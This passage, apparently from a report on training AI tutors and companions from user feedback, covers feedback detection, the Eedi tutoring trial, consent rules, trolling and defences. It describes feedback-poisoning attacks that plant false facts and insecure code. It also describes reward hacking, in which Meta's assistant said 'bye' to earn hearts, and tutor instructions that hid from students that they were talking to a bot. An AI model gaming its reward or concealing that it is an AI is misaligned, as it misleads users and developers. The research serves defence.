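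The definition matters even more for a tutor. When a student asks "Why do you multiply both terms?", the explanation may have been unclear, or the question may be a good sign that the student is thinking. A developer who counted every such question as a complaint would train the tutor to stop prompting them.

Software also makes mistakes in detecting feedback. In the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had read by hand, their language model flagged 134 instances, of which only 58 were right, and missed another 43 genuine ones. Many of the false alarms were debatable, and better models should make fewer mistakes. From the whole LMSYS collection, the model extracted 173,859 instances, of which perhaps 75,000 are genuine if the same error rate holds. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for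 perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about the same as between the experts themselves.

Sincere feedback can still be a poor guide to improving a model. Liu and colleagues found that the messages leading up to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS collection, many of these messages came from people who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. Other feedback applies only to the person who gave it, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. In Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a language model judged that only 47.9% of complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A person who checked 165 of these judgments agreed with 86% of them. An AI tutor could still use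 a complaint that applies to only one student to adjust its replies to that student.

People who chat with general assistants also want different things from students or companion users. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. About 60% wanted expert-level answers, while 24% wanted answers that beginners could follow. Most (85%) preferred a serious, formal tone, and only 5% preferred a casual, friendly one. A tutoring company that trained on these users' corrections would fit its product to people who know far more than a fourteen-year-old, and a companion company would end up with a chatbot that sounds rather stiff.

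### Whether these corrections improve answers

The evidence on whether users' complaints help a model improve its answers is disputed. Liu and colleagues took answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each, one using the complaint and one from the original question alone. A reward model then compared the two. In the LMSYS data, the replacements that used the complaint won only 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't.

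The team also trained two small models on the rewritten answers. Training on the complaint-informed answers gave better scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions, but worse scores in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users state clearly what they want, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows their instructions less closely.

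Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the judging was at fault. They took good answers to hard questions, mostly about maths and code, and had a model plant an error in each, such as swapping a cause with its effect. They then asked a large and a small model to improve the answers. The large model fixed 95.6% of the errors when it was given an explanation of them, and 86.3% when it wasn't. Explanations raised the small model's rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. For the cases where the large model had fixed the error only with feedback, they asked another strong model which of the large model's two answers was better. It chose the corrected answer only 55% of the time. The judge tended to miss the errors that the large model couldn't find without feedback, and it favoured answers with a more polished style.

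The planted errors make this a convincing test, because the researchers knew what needed fixing. They report similar results for 1,000 real complaints, but in that test the automatic check of whether an answer addressed the complaint agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24). They trained no models, so they haven't overturned the WildBench results, although GPT-4 did the scoring there too. A developer can reasonably conclude that corrections contain useful information, and that an AI judge is a poor way to check whether a model has used it.

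The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much a written comment adds to a thumbs-down. In a smaller sample, the small model fixed 49% of the planted errors unaided. It fixed 60% when told only that something was wrong, which is all a thumbs-down conveys, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. Students can seldom give this last, most useful kind of comment, because they are still learning how to fix such errors themselves.

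### What students do next

Every user leaves implicit signals, which are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, analysed 16,851 exchanges between students on a university AI course and a tutor running on GPT-4o mini. A language model identified 1,718 moments when a student seemed confused, for instance by repeating a question or an error. It then checked whether the student's next message showed understanding or more confusion.

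Students more often showed understanding after a reply that contained an example, a comparison or an analogy. Longer replies were associated with less understanding and more confusion. Encouraging language had no detectable association with either, which matters for buttons like Khanmigo's, where students can give the same thumbs-up for kindness as for good teaching. These associations don't establish causation, since a hard question may lead to both a long reply and a confused student. Sharmin and colleagues ask for controlled studies before anyone treats the results as design rules.

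A student who closes the window sends no next message, so this method can't distinguish students who understood from those who gave up.

### Paid raters

Raters can work from instructions and an answer key, but the company pays for every judgement, so the amount of data depends on the budget. Shi and colleagues compare several public collections of human preferences, which range from about 20,000 to 118,000 conversations. They built their own set of 20,281 from WildChat logs and used GPT-4 for most of the work that raters would have done.

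Paying people doesn't guarantee clear answers. When Shi and colleagues asked experts which of two replies better met a user's stated wishes, the experts agreed with each other 63% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the technical answers in their 2026 experiment, but found the task too difficult to give reliable results. The answers were so long that annotators lost track of small details, and they often lacked the expertise the subjects required.

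Raters also usually see only one reply or one conversation. That may be enough to catch a false statement about brackets, but it leaves a serious gap when they rate companions. *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, a Help Net Security summary of research on emotional harm, points out that raters score single responses and never see the cumulative effect on a relationship. If a companion tells a lonely user that it missed her all day, the message may look sweet to a rater who doesn't know she has received one like it every evening for a year.

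### Teachers who correct the tutor's messages

An expert who edits a reply provides more information than one who rates it, because the edit shows what was wrong and what would have been better. The best example is a trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025). Eedi runs an online maths platform used in British schools, and LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model with extra training for teaching. Experienced teachers reviewed every message LearnLM drafted before a student could see it.

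The trial lasted seven weeks in May and June 2025 and involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The students answered multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint after a mistake, and 74 to chat with a tutor. They also randomly assigned each chat to either one of 17 human tutors or LearnLM supervised by one of them. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, with instructions to ask guiding questions and not reveal the answer. The supervisors had to revise each of LearnLM's draft replies until they would have been happy to send it themselves.

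They approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The LearnLM Team reports no harmful content and only five factual errors. In one, LearnLM misquoted the student's answer, and in another it wrote "triangle" in Chinese characters.

The error count is probably too low, though. After the trial, tutors reviewed the messages that supervisors had edited or rewritten. The team doesn't describe a similar review of the 2,691 approved drafts, so errors that supervisors missed may not appear in the total. In addition, about a third of the edits were meant to make a message clearer or fit the facts of the conversation better, and the team counted very few of these as errors.

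Students did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor. The percentages below adjust for students' earlier performance.

| Help after a mistake | Got the same question right on retry | Got any later question in the unit right | Got the first question of the next unit right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

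The last column is the most interesting because students start the next unit, on a new topic, without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on this measure was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The team puts the probability that the advantage is real at 93.6%. Students answered this question on the same day as the tutoring, so the result doesn't measure what they remembered a month later. The trial also didn't test LearnLM alone, since a teacher supervised every message. Google and Eedi were testing their own products.

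The supervising tutors' edits show what they thought LearnLM lacked. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit (44.3%). LearnLM kept asking students to explain answers they had already got right, and tutors often cut this short because the students were getting annoyed. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no information about earlier sessions.

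A company could turn each edit into a training pair, with the teacher's version marked as better than the draft. The model would then learn, among other things, to let students go sooner. This may be wise, since a frustrated student learns little. But expert feedback, too, can favour comfort over learning, and the trial didn't compare edited messages with the original drafts, so we don't know whether that happened here.

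Feedback also went from the system to the tutors. Three of the five tutors whom the team interviewed said they had learned something about teaching from LearnLM's drafts. One, who had previously tried to work out each student's misconception herself, began asking students why they had chosen their answer. Another compared the experience to watching a colleague teach. The same tutors also taught without LearnLM, so if they used its questions in those sessions, the trial understates the difference between the two kinds of tutoring.

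Expert review cost less here than ordinary tutoring. In a small simulation after the trial, with other tutors playing the students, a tutor could handle 3.5 conversations at once with LearnLM's drafts and 2.3 without, though each conversation took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9. The team estimates that a supervised session costs £0.86, including less than half a penny for the AI, against £1.00 for a human tutor alone. At about eight messages a session, a teacher's judgement of one draft costs roughly 11 pence. That is cheap for expert feedback but far too expensive for an AI tutor that handles millions of conversations, so a company would have to review a sample. A supervisor with three or four students waiting may also approve a mediocre draft that she would have improved with more time.

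### Consent

Before the Eedi trial, the researchers told students that their tutors might use AI support, and each student agreed to take part. The chat window didn't show which sessions involved LearnLM. LearnLM's instructions also barred it from letting students know it was a bot, and included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. Concealing the source kept the comparison fair, and a person approved every message. But a company that reused those instructions without a person approving the messages would be deceiving children.

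Consent to a conversation is also different from consent to training. A student who presses thumbs-down knows that she is sending the company a judgement, but if she types "that's wrong" to the tutor, she may not expect anyone to extract the sentence and train a model on it. WildChat's users had at least clearly agreed to share their logs in exchange for free access. Khan Academy tells users that their feedback is crucial to Khanmigo's development, but doesn't say in its instructions for the buttons whether this includes training a model. That is worth spelling out, especially to children, because a company can delete a stored chat much more easily than it can remove the chat's influence from a trained model. Liu and colleagues also warn that training on people's dialogues could leak private information.

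China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which are specifically for AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April. Article 2, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft covered emotional interaction whether or not it was continuing. The final wording clearly includes companions and probably excludes a tutor that only explains algebra, but it might include a tutor with a name and a personality that asks about the student's day.

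Providers of AI companion services in China must carry out safety assessments, take measures against addiction, and give extra protection to minors and elderly users (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave the service (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). These duties limit how companies can safely use implicit signals. Training a companion to maximise return visits, for example, may teach it to encourage the dependence that the rules are meant to prevent.

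According to Digital Policy Alert, Article 13 also requires providers to identify risks to users' safety promptly and respond to them. This may protect a user in distress, but providers can hardly do it without monitoring some very private conversations, either themselves or with software, even if they never train on them.

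## Screening out false and malicious feedback

Feedback from users who agree to give it can still be wrong, and the remedy depends on why. An honest error is a sincere misjudgement, such as a student's thumbs-up for a wrong explanation that she believed. Trolling is false or abusive input from people who are bored, spiteful or testing the system. Feedback poisoning is dishonest feedback meant to change how a system treats everyone. It may come from a group voting together or from one person with many accounts.

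Honest errors tend to cancel out when many people vote, unless they all make the same mistake. Trolls usually misbehave repeatedly, so a developer can often recognise them from their past votes. A poisoner may vote honestly on everything except one topic, and then neither the average nor the voting record offers much protection. (A user who sincerely likes an answer that harms her is a separate problem, because her vote reports her preference accurately.)

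### Honest errors and polite thanks

Honest errors in feedback can ruin a model. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models attempt tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes. Most of the 127 runs took place in a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy a product for a simulated customer. When the true outcome served as the judge, a 0.6-billion-parameter model improved from 13 points out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 after one week but only 27 after two.

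Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge each attempt from the customer's reaction. One version scored politeness as approval. When a customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left after a failed search for loafers, the model gave the attempt the top score. Three of the five runs with that version fell to between 0 and 3 points after the first night. Each of those three had learned from at least one such farewell, and none from more than three.

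A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs still scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But this version also missed more real approval, so the model received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when success was judged by the true outcome. By day 60, those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

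Interpreting feedback more accurately can't help when users don't know whether the AI did what they asked. In a customer-service test, simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking. They thanked it sincerely, and the system interpreting their feedback understood them correctly, but the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations that system accepted. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the accepted conversations fell from completing 23% of tasks to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes also lowered the completion rate, to 13%, so bad feedback probably explains only part of the fall.

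All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, the models were tiny, and most of what they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase. Across 97 two-week runs, models that learned from more failures ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81), but this is partly circular because a collapsed model produces little except failures. The first night allows a fairer comparison, since every run started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 shop runs with a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and its model had never learned from anything.

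### Trolls, from Tay to BlenderBot 3

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental social media chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, on 23 March 2016. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. By 25 March the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

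Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users but, as PCWorld pointed out, didn't explain how it worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat offensive phrases, which it then learned. If Tay only repeated the phrases, it is an example of a badly protected product rather than a model retrained by bad feedback.

Meta accounted for the risk of trolls when it put BlenderBot 3, a general-purpose chatbot, on a public website in August 2022. Adults in the United States could give each message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) had paid raters check a sample of these votes, and the raters agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The comparison was a stricter test for likes, because a message counted as disliked if any one of three raters objected to it.

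*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger check, which used the majority judgment of three raters. The raters judged 90% of liked messages to be good, but also 82.5% of messages without any vote, so a like added only a little information. They also approved of 46% of the messages that users had reported as inappropriate. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differing views of what makes a good reply, rather than from trolling.

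Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's participants as adversarial, because a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in their conversations. Much of their feedback still seems to have been genuine. When adversarial participants marked a message as off topic or nonsensical, paid raters agreed slightly more often than when other participants did. A developer who deleted all feedback from abusive conversations would therefore lose some accurate reports, including some about how the chatbot behaves under provocation.

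*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of keeping useful feedback and dropping the rest. In its test, each simulated user supplied about ten messages labeled safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels. In the main condition, half the users were honest and half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

The most successful filter divides the labelled messages into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and compares the classifier's predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. It repeats this until it has checked every part. It then discards everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. From the remaining users, it discards only the labels that disagree. The table gives the final classifier's error rate with this filter and with simpler ones.

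| Filter | Honest users only | Half are trolls who reverse most labels | Half are trolls who label subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing whole users worked less well than removing single labels, because even the trolls labelled some messages correctly. Combining the two methods came closest to perfect removal. It removed 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples. Taking account of each user's other messages also improved detection on a small set of real BlenderBot 3 messages, though in that test Ju and colleagues were looking for bad messages rather than false votes.

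The last column of the table shows a serious weakness in the filters. When trolls submitted only subtly worded abuse and always labelled it safe, all three filters made the classifier worse than having no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. The filters judge a label by how well it fits the other labels, so they fail when there are no correct labels to contradict the false ones.

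### When a few votes can change the answer

A small share of dishonest votes can plant false information in a model, even when most of the feedback is honest. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the replies. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the retrained model gave the false information to other users. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions, and afterwards it did so in up to 65%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%.

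The number of bad votes mattered more than their share. In the financial test, 100 poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. Even when ordinary examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes do little to counteract the poisoned ones because they mostly concern other subjects. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effect.

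The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It repeated false facts only after very heavy poisoning, and did so in just 16% of answers even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned. The model learned insecure programming habits more easily, showing them in 60% of open-ended coding answers with the original 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than overwriting a fact.

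The training method also mattered. Most of these results come from a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, the reported rates were only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. All the experiments used small open models of about 7 billion parameters and simulated feedback. Commercial developers may have filters that would stop the attack, but they can't assume that a large volume of honest votes would.

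A large volume of votes offers little protection against a small group that targets a topic few others vote on. Suppose an AI tutor collects 100,000 votes in a month, including one each from 30 people who agree to vote for answers claiming that a certain energy drink improves memory. Their votes are only 0.03% of the total. But if only 12 other students vote on answers about the drink, all of them honestly, the group casts 71% of the votes on that topic.

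A check on the whole month's votes would almost certainly miss the group's 30 votes, which would change the overall approval rate by at most 0.03 percentage points even if all were thumbs-up. A check on the topic would show three and a half times as many votes as the honest students cast, and a reversed majority. The developer needs to check the topic before running a filter based on agreement, because the group has 71% of the topic's votes and could make the 12 honest students look like the trolls.

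The total across all topics still needs checking, because an attacker can spread false votes thinly. Two false votes on each of 5,000 topics would go unnoticed on any single topic, but together they come to 10,000 votes, a tenth of the month's total. If the same few accounts cast them, the pattern would be obvious when votes are compared across topics.

Topic checks also raise false alarms. If a teacher sets 30 students the same exercise, their votes may arrive in one evening and mostly agree. With 5,000 topics, a check that wrongly flags 1% of them each month gives the developer 50 false alarms to examine. Holding a flagged topic back from training until someone has looked at it therefore makes more sense than deleting its votes automatically.

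### What the defences cost

Limiting each account to one vote per topic would greatly weaken an attacker who has only one account. If one person had cast all 30 votes for the energy drink, the limit would have cut their share to one vote in 13, or 8%. None of the studies above tested such a limit, and it does nothing against 30 real people with their own accounts. An attacker can also open more accounts, unless the company makes this difficult by asking for a phone number or a school login. Those checks would discourage some honest people from voting, especially companion users who talk about private matters. Students who share a tablet and an account would also have to share a vote.

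**Weighting by past reliability.** A developer can give more weight to people whose earlier votes proved accurate. If the 30 energy-drink votes came from new accounts that each counted for a tenth of a vote, and the 12 honest voters had full weight, the attackers' share would fall from 71% to 20%. If six of the honest voters were also new, the attackers' share would be 31%. This method gives new users little influence, and a patient attacker can earn full weight by voting honestly for a few months.

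The greater danger is that a filter will count users as reliable only when they agree with the majority. Students who learned to write three and a half as 3,5 might all mark down a tutor that reads it as two separate numbers. Their votes would resemble a coordinated attack, because they are a small group who vote alike and disagree with most other users. The filter that Ju and colleagues tested would tend to remove these students entirely if they disagreed with its predictions often enough. To avoid this, the developer could measure reliability only on questions with a known answer, and have someone read the disputed replies before discarding a group's votes.

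**Checking facts against trusted sources.** The developer checks the claim that the votes support, so it doesn't matter how many people voted or who they were. If no sound medical source supports the claim that the energy drink improves memory, the tutor shouldn't learn to repeat it. Someone has to choose the sources and keep them up to date. Automatic checks, like Khan Academy's maths detector, miss many errors. A source can also be wrong or incomplete. Speakers of a regional dialect may correctly report a meaning that the dictionary leaves out, and a strict check would reject their feedback. Many of the votes a companion receives, such as those on whether a reply was kind or intrusive, can't be checked against any source.

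**Trusted raters.** Xu and colleagues used BlenderBot 3's data to train reward models that predict whether a message was good. A model trained on 94,428 user votes was right 80.7% of the time, and filtering out unreliable users raised this only to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 paid judgements reached 88.8%. Paid raters also supplied the test answers, which favours the model trained on their judgements, but the gap is large given that this model had about a quarter as much data. Adding the filtered user votes to the paid judgements raised accuracy to 89.2% but lowered it from 90.4% to 87.6% on a separate safety test.

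Because raters are expensive, a company would do best to send them only the topics that its other checks have flagged. Reviewing the energy-drink answers would take a few minutes. But raters can miss things too. If none of them grew up writing 3,5, they may side with the tutor, and the students' complaint will then seem to have been proven wrong.

**Removing the most influential comparisons.** Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose a defence for DPO that doesn't try to identify attackers. Each pair of answers pushes the model's parameters in some direction during training. In the simplified models that Yang and colleagues analyse, swapping the winner and the loser changes that push by a fixed amount:

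size of the change = β × (distance between the two answers' features)

The features are numbers that describe an answer, and β is a training setting like the one in RLHF. The developer can calculate this amount before training, so they can remove the K pairs that would do the most damage if reversed, where K is the largest number of false labels they expect. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

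This treats all users alike, but it discards honest judgements about the answers that differ most, which may be the most informative ones. If there was no attack, the developer has distorted its data without any benefit. The mathematical guarantees cover reversed labels in an existing collection, whereas the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* adds new examples. Yang and colleagues have so far run only small preliminary experiments with the method on more realistic models.

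Delaying updates gives a developer time to compare topics, consult raters and test the new model before anyone uses it. Meta, for example, trained BlenderBot 3 on large batches of collected feedback and didn't update the model during conversations. Kongsilp's models, which trained every night with no one checking, could collapse after a single evening's mistakes. But a delay doesn't by itself remove false or malicious feedback, and it also slows the response to honest complaints. If a companion has started giving dangerous advice, the company should change its instructions or restore an earlier version the same day, and leave only the retraining for later.

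## Training the model on the feedback

Most of the feedback left after screening is votes on single replies. A thumbs-up on one explanation of brackets doesn't compare it with another, but the Bradley-Terry formula requires a preferred and a rejected reply to the same prompt. Developers who want to train on such votes must either turn them into scores or use a method that works without pairs. They must also decide how strongly to train the model towards replies that users vote for.

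### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

The most direct approach is to train a classifier that takes a conversation and a reply and estimates the probability of a thumbs-up. As with pairs, training corrects it most strongly when it is confidently wrong. The classifier can then score replies nobody has voted on, including several replies to the same prompt, so it can serve as a reward model.

A model trained on ratings of single answers can be nearly as accurate as one trained on paired comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a public collection of paired comparisons, kept one random answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if raters had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A classifier trained on these single answers was 3% less accurate at picking the raters' favourite than a reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became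 marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But these labels came from raters who had seen both answers, whereas a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down also depends on her mood, the topic and how the conversation has gone.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, skips the classifier and trains the model on the votes themselves. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. For each reply that received a vote, KTO computes

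gain = log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

and compares it with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the new model has drifted from the starting model overall. Training then tries to increase these values:

liked reply: weight × sigmoid(β × (gain − z))

disliked reply: weight × sigmoid(β × (z − gain))

A thumbs-up therefore pushes the change in a reply's probability above the general drift, and a thumbs-down pushes it below. Because the sigmoid flattens at both ends, a reply that is already far from the reference point has little further effect. The weights let a developer correct for unequal numbers of votes. With 9,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down, counting each thumbs-down nine times gives the two sides equal influence.

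KTO suits a team that has plenty of votes and doesn't want to build and maintain a reward model. But it learns only from replies that users have already judged, and it gives the team no score for checking the next version.

A developer who has a classifier or reward model can use it to select training examples. The program samples several replies to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the model to imitate it. This is called best-of-N sampling, or rejection sampling when the program also discards replies below a threshold. Suppose a tutor gives a hint half the time and the full solution half the time, and the full solution scores higher. If the program samples four replies, it keeps a hint only when all four are hints, which happens 1 time in 16. A model that copied the selected replies perfectly would then give a hint about 6% of the time, and after a second round,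 once in 65,536 replies. A score gap of a tenth of a point would have the same effect here as a gap of ten points, because the program keeps the highest-scoring reply either way.

Best-of-N is a sensible choice when a developer doesn't fully trust the scores, because training by imitation is simple and someone can read the selected replies before training. If the candidates come from the model itself, a single round also can't teach it anything it couldn't already write.

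Reinforcement learning can change the model more, because it repeatedly samples responses from the model as it changes and rewards those that score highest. It makes sense when developers can combine predicted approval with other rewards, such as helpfulness and safety, that are good enough to prevent the model from being optimized for approval at the expense of those qualities.

### Training Meta's assistant to earn hearts

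Han and colleagues tried this combined approach on Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. The team chose hearts partly because they were easy to interpret and partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. New users who hearted a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher.

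The classifier learned from a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. It treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, including good answers that people read before closing the app. Even so, it predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals.

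The team then trained three versions of the assistant. Each had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
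| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain has a 95% interval of about 1% to 19%, but Han and colleagues calculated that interval as if every prompt were independent. One enthusiastic user can send many prompts and add many hearts, so the true uncertainty is greater.

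Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only differences between scores affect the reward model's predictions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a modest drop of 0.25 points means raters would prefer the original version's answer in about 56% of comparisons.

Training on hearts mainly changed the assistant's tone, making it more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, so a company that makes AI companions would probably see a larger effect than one that makes AI tutors.

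The assistant also started saying goodbye at the wrong time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often add one as they leave. The classifier learned this association, and the assistant then learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish several times, the version with the most weight on hearts said goodbye almost every turn. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the developer didn't intend. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often. Many of those questions were only offers of further help, but a tutor that stopped ending its replies with questions would be much worse at teaching.

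Han and colleagues limited the problem by reducing the weight on hearts. They suggest a future version could reward predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that saying goodbye would be rewarded only when the user was leaving. They haven't tested this, and they don't report whether people who used the heart-trained versions came back more often, although that was part of the reason for choosing hearts.

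### How Meta trained its companion characters

*CharacterFlywheel* is the fullest public account of training a companion product on its users' conversations. The product lets people create characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's team wanted to increase engagement but could not directly calculate how changing the model's parameters would affect the number of people who return the next day. So the team trained reward models to approximate engagement, trained the chat model to score well on them, and released it. Users' conversations with the new model supplied data for the next round.

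Meta couldn't train on all of its traffic, so it selected a sample. Software removed conversations that failed privacy or safety checks, then near-duplicates. It also adjusted the mix so that at least 10% of the sample came from the start of a conversation and no single character supplied more than 3%. To find difficult prompts, the team first picked those whose replies had the lowest average scores. That sample contained four times too many romantic and other role-play prompts, because replies in long conversations tended to score lower. The team switched to prompts where the scores of several sampled replies varied most.

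Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. The team filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to judge by those alone.

The resulting preference model, which supplied the main reward, went out of date quickly. A version trained on data up to late September 2024 matched the annotators' choices on 57% of the next batch of comparisons from saved conversations, and on 50%, the level expected by chance, of those from chats that annotators held themselves. After the team added this October batch to the training data, the figures for the same batch rose to 72% and 64%. A company that trains against an older reward model may therefore be following preferences that no longer apply to its product.

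The team also trained smaller models to predict users' behaviour, including whether a user would continue within ten minutes, add a heart, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. It used the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up to help select replies for training.

Each new chat model then went through four stages:

- **Rejection sampling.** Several candidate replies were generated for recent user prompts, and the program kept the best one if its score passed a threshold.
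- **Imitation.** Llama 3.1, a general model with 70 billion parameters, learned to copy the selected replies, along with safety examples and some of its original training data.
- **Direct preference optimisation.** A small set of paired answers fixed urgent problems with safety and style.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised on recent conversations, with the preference model supplying the reward and a KL penalty limiting the change.

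In an A/B test, reinforcement learning on prompts from conversations with the latest version increased active users' engagement by 10.6% compared with prompts from older versions. But recent conversations also contain the previous version's habits, and training on them can amplify a habit that the reward model never rewarded. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team now cleans the prompts as well as monitoring the rewards.

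### Fifteen versions and one clear failure

After the public launch, Meta tested each new version against the existing one for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. Engagement breadth is the average share of test days on which a user engaged. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement, apparently measured in messages sent, among users who engaged at least once.

Depth alone can mislead because it leaves out people who stay away. If a new version drove off users who send two messages a week and kept those who send fifty, depth would rise but breadth would fall, so a developer needs both measures.

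The table shows the results for the eight versions after launch. A reward model's win rate is the share of prompts on which it scores the new version's reply above the previous version's. "Internal" prompts come from conversations with staff and contractors.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
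| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
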